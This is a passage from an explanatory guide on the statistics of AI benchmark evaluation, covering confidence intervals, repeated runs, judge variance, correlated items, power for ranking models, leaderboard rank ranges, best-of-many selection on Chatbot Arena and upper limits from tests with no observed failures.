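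Bootstrap intervals failed too. A bootstrap draws 50 items with replacement from the 50 that the model answered, recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each redraw can contain only outcomes that occurred in the test, so if the model got every item right, every redraw scores 100% and the interval again has no width.

The simulation favours the Bayesian method because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior, so its average coverage was guaranteed to be correct. Bowyer and colleagues also tried accuracies concentrated near the top or bottom of the range, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal intervals. Wilson's method uses no prior, so its good result is more informative.

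Arawjo's simulations with 15 to 100 items, some using subsets of real benchmark results, again favoured the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, reached its target coverage for scores on a scale but became too wide as the number of items grew. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

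Miller, by contrast, recommends the normal approximation as the standard method. This is only a partial disagreement, because Miller states that the formula needs a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. Both papers recommend error bars on every score and warn that related items need special treatment. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues show that it fails on small tests.

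HumanEval, a coding test among Miller's examples, falls between these sizes, with 164 problems. If a model solves 137 of them, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that would rarely matter. If it solves all 164, the normal interval has no width, while the Wilson interval's lower limit is 97.7%. How much the choice of interval matters therefore depends as much on how close the score is to 0% or 100% as on the number of items. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no cut-off, and argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. That is a good reason to use the Wilson interval for all pass-or-fail scores.

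Large benchmarks can also contain small samples. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote, FrontierMath had about 300 very hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A score for one category needs an interval based on the items in that category.

Some metrics are not simple averages, so neither the Wilson formula nor the basic normal one applies. An example is the F1 score for detectors, which combines the share of bad cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine:

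F1 = 2 × caught cases / (2 × caught cases + false alarms + missed cases)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for F1. The analyst adds one to each of the four counts (caught cases, false alarms, missed cases and harmless cases left alone) and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The analyst then draws thousands of possible sets of rates from this distribution, calculates F1 for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values as the interval. In their simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

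### More runs or more items?

Extra runs per item reduce only the within-item variance. If the tester runs every item K times and averages the results, the variance, before any error by a judge, is:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

Miller gives an example where the model's success rates on different items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. The table applies these variances to a 50-item test and compares repeated answers to the same items with an equal number of answers to new items.

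| Answers graded | Standard error, 50 items repeated | Standard error, new items answered once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 5.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| No limit | 4.1 points | 0 |

Running each item four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of runs removes more than two-thirds of it. An analyst who ran 50 items ten times each and treated the 500 answers as independent would report a standard error of 2.2 points, half the correct figure. Adding new items is better than rerunning old ones when a new item costs no more than a rerun. Running each item a few times makes sense for expert-written tasks, where an item may cost thousands of times as much as a run.

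For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This removes all within-item variance, so the tester doesn't need to repeat items.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in a model's answers by making it always pick the most likely one. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of success rates, the model would always be right on half the items and always wrong on the rest. The between-item variance would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, cancelling the gain from removing the randomness, and repeated runs would no longer help. A temperature of zero can also bias the score. If success rates range evenly from one-third to 100%, average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature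 and 75% at zero.

The 92.5% agreement between single runs and the majority verdict in *The Instability of Safety* pools four temperatures. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three runs raised the pooled figure to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the runs being checked were among the 20 that determined the majority, so using all 20 would give 100% agreement by definition.

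The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. That is sensible for deciding which prompts a model refuses, but a tester who wants the overall refusal rate would usually do better running three times as many prompts once each. Repeats are more useful on topics where runs often disagree, such as copyright. Fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed on 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, but on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The paper sorted prompts by keyword, so these groups are rough.

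### What the judge adds

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same text. *The Instability of Safety* tested this on prompts to which a model had given five identical responses. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave inconsistent verdicts on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Random errors like these partly cancel out over many items, and grading several answers to each item further reduces their effect.

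Adding prompts or runs does not remove consistent differences between judges. Two judge models graded the same 17,520 responses from Llama 3.1 8B (876 prompts, 20 runs each). Llama 3.1 70B classified 83.1% of them as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 79.3%. This gap of 3.8 points is nearly three times the standard error of a single run over the 876 prompts, which is about 1.35 points. A confidence interval computed from either judge's verdicts alone would not account for the gap.

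The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the Llama and Qwen 2.5 responses that both graded. This agreement does not show that either judge is accurate, and the study has no human labels to check them against. Estimating a judge's bias requires human labels for a random sample of responses, as in prediction-powered inference.

### Related items count for less

The standard formulas assume that items are independent, but many tests contain groups of related items. A safety benchmark may include ten paraphrases of one harmful request, or the same jailbreak wrapped around ten requests. If a model refuses one item in a group, it will probably refuse the others, so they add less information than independent items would.

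To see how much less, suppose every item has variance σ², every family has m items, and two items in the same family have correlation ρ. The sum of the scores in one family has a variance of mσ² from the individual items, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of a family's sum = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A test with n items has n/m independent families. Adding their variances and dividing by n² gives:

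variance of the score = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. For 500 prompts in families of 10 with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the prompts give about as much precision as 263 independent ones. In families of 50 with the same correlation, they would give only as much as 85.

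Writing more variations on the same requests soon stops helping. If the test makers expanded each of those 50 families from 10 prompts to 100, the 5,000 prompts would be equivalent to 459 independent ones, and further variations could not raise that figure above 500. Adding 50 new families of 10 instead would make 1,000 prompts, equivalent to 526 independent ones.

The same formula applies to repeated runs if we treat each item as a family of answers. In Miller's example, the correlation between two answers to the same item is (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6), or one-third. Ten answers to each of 50 items therefore give the same precision as 500 / (1 + 9/3) = 125 independent items answered once, which results in the 4.5-point standard error in the table above.

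In practice nobody knows ρ in advance, and families vary in size. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect from the scores themselves:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − average) × (sⱼ − average)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same family. If a model tends to get items in a family right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the variance grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on the benchmarks DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems translated into several languages.

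| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 questions |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 questions |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 questions |

The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its estimate is less precise than it should be for a test of that size. Solving the design effect formula for the correlation within families gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM.

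Clustered standard errors can be too small when a test has few items and families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that allowed for families kept the right coverage at every test size. That model again had an advantage because it matched the process that generated the data. The simulation settings also imply a median correlation of about 0.6 between items in the same family, which is higher than in any of Miller's three benchmarks. The problem may therefore be milder in ordinary tests, but a clustered standard error from five or ten families is still unreliable.

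Whether to apply the correction depends on which requests the claim covers. If it covers many possible harmful requests and the 50 families are a sample of them, differences between families add uncertainty. If it covers only those 50 requests and the tester drew the wordings of each at random, the families are strata, and differences between them add no uncertainty.

### Estimating the variances together

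Items can be related in several ways at once, for example by sharing both a jailbreak and a language. Mixed models can handle this by estimating a separate variance for each source. A simple version for right-or-wrong items is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the item

Here p is the chance of a right answer. The analyst estimates each AI model's ability but treats each item's easiness as a random draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. A wide curve means a large variance between items.

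Suppose a model has an ability of 1.4, which gives it an 80% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly. Its chance is 60% on an item one unit harder and 92% on an item one unit easier. Those two average 76%, which is below 80% because the easier item raises the chance by only 12 points while the harder one lowers it by 20. Generalized accuracy is therefore the model's average chance across items of all difficulties, which can differ from its chance on an item of average difficulty.

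Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the answers of their 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The estimates of item difficulty showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the language models found the questions. Either language models struggle with different questions than people do, or the labels are wrong even for people.

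An analyst can check some of the assumptions behind the narrower intervals against the data, but this is difficult with few items. Arawjo notes that mixed models are hard to fit to small evaluations. A mixed model also cannot correct for biased selection.

The approach also suits studies that ask the same safety questions under several conditions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used questions from SafetyBench and BBQ, a test of social bias, and varied settings such as the use of search. Its statistical models include a random term for each prompt, so that repeated answers to one prompt aren't counted as answers to different prompts.

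*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a related method that treats the items' success rates as draws from a mixture of beta distributions, so that the results on all items inform the estimate for each one. With five runs per item, its estimates closely followed those from 80 runs. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed to estimate how often at least one of several attempts will succeed, but it doesn't reduce the number of items needed.

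### Three recent results

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, by solving 42 of its 43 problems. This result gives an exact confidence interval of about 88% to 99.9% for the model's accuracy on similar problems. The normal approximation gives 93% to 102%, which has an impossible upper limit. Even a perfect score would have a lower limit of 92%. These intervals assume the problems are a random sample, but mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark, so the uncertainty about accuracy on research mathematics is larger.

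METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper limit is 6.5 times the lower one, even though the test suite has 228 tasks. Only five of those tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so very few can show where the model begins to fail. If a model solved three of five such tasks, the exact interval for its success rate would be 15% to 95%. Adding a hundred one-hour tasks would barely narrow the estimate of the horizon. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

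The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Two of its results on one range were 3 completions in 10 attempts and 6 in 10. The exact intervals are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so both rates are very uncertain, and chance could easily produce the gap between them. A thousand more attempts would measure each success rate on that range precisely, but AISI would need results from more ranges to estimate how much success varies from one network to another.

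## How many items are needed to rank two systems?

A test can give a fair idea of how good each of two systems is and still be too small to show which is better. For example, AISI recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts for one system and 6 in 10 for another. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each system to have a good chance of confirming the difference. Most systems that people want to rank differ by much less.

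### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Testers usually call a gap between two scores significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. The observed gap varies around the true gap, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. The smallest detectable difference, meaning the smallest true gap that would produce a significant result 80% of the time, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

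If each system answers its own random sample, the variances of the two scores add up. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of items gives:

items per system = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated from the unrounded values. A tester needs about 900 items per system (7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025) to tell 80% from 85%, and about 3,800 to tell 80% from 82.5%.

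### Giving both systems the same items

Two systems can usually answer the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. A batch of unusually easy items raises both scores, and the increase largely cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap at all. The number of shared items needed is therefore approximately:

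shared items = 7.85 × (share that only one system gets right) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose system A alone is right on 10% of items, B alone on 5%, both on 75% and neither on 10%. Their accuracies are again 85% and 80%, but now 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 470 shared items, are enough. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one system would be right on 29% of items and pairing would save nothing. Real models tend to find the same items hard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.)

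The standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With 200 shared items, A would typically win 20 and B 10. Thirty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time, so A's five-point lead isn't significant. With 470 items, A would win about 47 and B about 23, and 70 tosses split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

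The table shows the smallest detectable difference between two systems that each score about 80%. The last column applies when one system is right and the other wrong on 16% of items.

| Items | Separate samples | Shared items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 200 | 11.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 500 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

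The last column would change for a different pair of systems. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a test can detect a smaller difference between two systems when they rarely disagree. With 200 items, the smallest detectable difference is 4.4 points if exactly one of the two systems is right on 5% of items, and 8.9 points if exactly one is right on 20%. Two versions of one model are therefore often easier to rank than two unrelated models with the same difference in scores.

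Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference, which should be 1/12, and correcting this reduces the number to about 730. But the example assumes that the tester scores each item by the model's probability of answering correctly. If each model instead gives a single answer per question, graded right or wrong, the tester needs about 3,600 questions under otherwise the same assumptions. With 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.

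### How small safety benchmarks are

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used collections of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some published evaluations used as few as 40. If two attacks each succeed about half the time and a tester treats their results as independent samples, 40 prompts are enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more.

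Beyer and colleagues rechecked a claim by OpenAI researchers that the company's o1 model was better than its rivals both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. They read the scores off a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Correct responses | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful prompts) | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
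| XSTest (250 harmless prompts) | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The public results support only the first half of the claim. But Beyer and colleagues used a test for separate samples, even though both models answered the same prompts. The XSTest gap would be significant under an exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired answers, if there were no more than 20 prompts that only one model got right. This is possible, since o1 failed 18 prompts and Claude failed 28, but the chart doesn't show how many prompts both models failed. OpenAI also had larger private test sets, which Beyer and colleagues say do support the claim.

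A small p-value doesn't rule out a mistake by the judge. When people instead of a model graded the StrongREJECT responses, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.38.

### Detecting a halved failure rate

Comparisons are hardest when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* simulated tests of two models, one failing on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. The table shows how often tests of various sizes would detect the improvement.

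| Benchmark | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% |

With 520 prompts, the worse model fails about five times and the better one two or three times, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which detects only an improvement, or 4,670 with the usual two-sided test.

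The paper is a preprint by a single author, Bandana Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security company. Her arithmetic is easy to check, though. The formula for separate samples also gives 4,670, and a one-sided version gives AdvBench a power of 24%, close to the simulated figure. The calculation assumes a 1% failure rate, and only the number of prompts differs between benchmarks. XSTest and SafetyBench don't measure compliance with harmful requests, so their rows describe compliance tests of the same size rather than the benchmarks as they are actually used.

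When failures are rare, the number of prompts per model needed to detect a halving of the failure rate with a two-sided test is roughly 47 divided by the original rate. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, that is about 470,000 prompts per model. Common failures need far fewer prompts, and Kaur finds that most of the benchmarks she examined are large enough to detect a halving when the original rate is 8%.

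Her calculation treats the two models' results as separate samples, so it overestimates the number of prompts needed when both models answer the same ones. In the best case, the new model fixes half of the old model's failures and adds no new ones. About 1,600 shared prompts would then be enough, because the old model would fail on around eight that the new model passes. That is still three times the size of AdvBench, and any new failures would increase the number needed.

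### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

A developer might run AdvBench before and after an update and report no significant change in safety. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a one-sided test would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% more than three times out of four. The report would be accurate but weak evidence that the update did no harm.

In the example with 200 shared items, A leads by five points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 points in B's favour to 10.3 points in A's. The result is compatible with the two systems being equal and with A having a large advantage.

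To show that two systems are about equally good, a tester has to choose a margin too small to matter and collect enough items that the confidence interval for the difference between the systems fits entirely inside it. Suppose the margin is two percentage points either way, and on 15% of items one system is right and the other is wrong. If the systems are equally accurate, the tester needs about 3,900 shared items for an 80% chance of showing it.

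A barely significant result is also less reliable than it seems. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Kotawala compared gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items. The p-value was 0.049 with the approximate McNemar test and 0.054 with the exact one, so whether the gap is significant at the 0.05 level depends on which version the analyst uses. Even if the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a new sample of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many items.

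Low power also makes significant results misleading. If a test can rarely detect the true difference, the comparisons that reach significance are mostly those in which chance exaggerated it.

### Better on these items, or on items like them?

All these calculations concern generalized accuracy, not benchmark accuracy. If each model always gives the same answer to the same item, comparing two models' benchmark accuracy requires no significance test, because even a one-item lead is a true difference on that benchmark.

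When answers vary from run to run, a lead can be significant for the items in a benchmark but not for the population they were sampled from. Suppose two models each answer 200 items ten times. Each model's success rates on individual items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the gap between their average scores is then 1.3 points for these 200 items and 2.4 points for the population. A four-point lead is three standard errors for the 200 items but only 1.7 for the population, so it is significant only for the 200 items.

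### From pairs to leaderboards

A leaderboard of nine models has 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false differences on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, a gap has to exceed 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, and keeping 80% power takes about twice as many items. For example, telling a score of 80% from one of 85% would take about 980 shared items instead of 470.

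Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. In *evalci*, a paper about a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method to nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 over Llama 3 8B.

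This is fairly weak evidence that those ranks are noise. All three adjusted p-values were 0.065, just over the limit, and each gap is significant on its own under the ordinary formula. The models' answers to individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas treated the scores as separate samples. He acknowledges that a paired test would probably find more of the gaps significant. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' answers, all three would be.

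Kotawala did have individual answers, and looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. He required the gap between adjacent models in the ranking to reach 2.8 standard errors (a p-value of about 0.005). This is stricter than Chandrahas's standard, so gaps he calls "unresolved" can still be statistically significant. Four of the nine gaps fell short, and six did when he allowed for questions in the same subject being related. That adjustment is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects, and it matters only if the claim extends to subjects outside the test.

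### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The MMLU comparison gives these ranges:

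| Model | Accuracy | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 1–2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 1–2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 87.3% | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.6% | 5–6 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 82.6% | 5–6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.9% | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.7% | 8–9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.4% | 8–9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are clearly the top two, but the data don't settle which is first.

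Because the correction covers all 36 comparisons, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges are correct. An analyst who cares about one model chosen in advance can correct for only its eight comparisons and may get a narrower range. But people often ask about the winner after seeing the leaderboard. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the wider ranges remain valid for any models chosen after seeing the results. It also suggests ignoring differences too small to matter. In its data, ranks that had been clearly separate overlapped once gaps of up to two points counted as ties.

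Bootstrapping the items and recording each model's rank in every redraw is a simple way to get a range for each rank, but it can be unreliable when models are tied or nearly tied, which is when readers most need an accurate range. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found in simulations that the method works when all the models truly differ. When some were tied, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on pairwise tests.

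Neuhof and Benjamini also separate a model's rank on the tasks in the leaderboard from its rank on a new task of a similar kind. With more items per task, the range of possible ranks on the leaderboard tasks narrows towards a single rank. The range for a new task stays wide if the model does well on some tasks and badly on others. Adding more tasks doesn't shrink this range, because the model's performance really does vary between tasks. A company choosing a model for a task that isn't on the leaderboard needs the range for a new task.

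### Publishing the best of many

Even a correctly calculated interval is too optimistic if a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a variant that was lucky. If the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of 50 about 2.25.

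Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that scored models using people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

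To see how much this could help, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena, as the platform now calls itself, replied that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the higher score exploits that noise. Arena argues more convincingly that the effect is small. It estimates that the best of 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in.

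Arena's estimate is plausible for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 variants would be rated about 14 points too high. After another 3,000 votes on that variant, half of the excess would remain if the site kept counting the earlier votes.

Singh and colleagues suggest a much larger effect, but their figures are inconsistent. In their summary, testing ten variants raises the top score by about 100 points in a simulation, while in the text, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ, which the researchers chose.

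Some of the gain is also real, because a developer who tests variants that differ in quality is likely to pick a better one. Singh and colleagues raise a separate concern, that developers who don't know about private testing can't use it. Arena says its policy was public and open to everyone. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

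Arena said that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A developer who tries ten prompts or ten versions of a detector on one test set can likewise remove the bias that comes from picking the winner by scoring it again on new items and reporting only the second score.

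## What does a test with no observed failures show?

A test in which a system never fails puts an upper limit on its failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. GPT-5.4, for example, passed every Challenging Prompt on extremism but still produced some extremist content after release.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the population and a tester draws n items independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

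(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 60 operations and no complications has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 5%.

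With no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A single failure would raise that limit to only 0.91%. Lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts with no failures. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, about 3.7/n for n prompts with no failures.

The same formula gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate will pass without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates it for tests of various sizes:

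| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. If one model has no failures on 5,000 prompts and another has none on 520, the first model's limit is about a tenth as high only because its test was larger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which takes a Bayesian approach, warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire when later decisions rely on them. It recommends a prior based on what the analyst knows, because priors meant to be neutral can give different limits. After n clean trials, the limit is again about 3/n with a flat prior, but about 1.9/n with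 Jeffreys's prior, another common default.

### When is a clean result strong evidence?

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less often than some rate they consider too high. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate of half that. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, and it changes the odds on the higher one as follows:

odds after = odds before × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

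With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the factor in brackets, raised to the power of 520, is 0.073. Someone who thought rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely before the test should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With p = 0.1%, the factor raised to the same power is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

One failure can be evidence for either the higher or the lower failure rate. A failure on any given prompt is twice as likely under the higher rate, but the 519 passes favour the lower one. The table shows how much each result changes the odds.

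| Rival failure rates | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7× towards the lower | 6.8× towards the lower |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7× towards the lower | 1.8× towards the lower |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3× towards the lower | 1.5× towards the higher |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03× towards the lower | 1.95× towards the higher |

At a rate of 1%, the tester would expect about five failures, so seeing only one is a good sign.

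When p is small, seeing no failures in n prompts divides the odds that the failure rate is p rather than p/2 by about e^(np/2). Seeing exactly one failure multiplies those odds by about 2 / e^(np/2). The two changes are equally large when np = ln 2, or p ≈ 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. A clean result is stronger evidence than one failure only when p is above this value.

Kaur presents this as a corrective to the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The point is fair but less dramatic than it sounds. Above about 0.27%, both results favour the lower rate, so the comparison is between two reassuring results. The range in which a clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate is only 0.13% to 0.27%.

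The more useful formula gives the lowest failure rate that a test can address. If the tester can afford N trials and wants a clean result to change the odds by a factor of F, the higher of the two rates must be at least:

p_min ≈ ln F / [N × (1 − r)]

r is the lower rate divided by the higher one, so it is 0.5 in the examples above. With 100,000 trials and rates that differ by a factor of 2, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

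The factor should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, needs a factor of 100. A test with no failures reaches that factor with 915 prompts if the rate in question is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### What counts as a trial

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always treated all ten alike, there would be only 52 independent trials and the upper limit would be 5.6%. Real prompts are less closely related than that, but the tester can't estimate their correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate it from a model that sometimes fails, or assume a cautious value.

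The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because it defines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline replies produces a higher failure rate, which is easier to measure with a test of the same size. A judge that misses failures produces a lower rate, which is harder to measure. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(ns). For example, if it catches half of them, a test of 520 prompts with no observed failures gives an upper limit of 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

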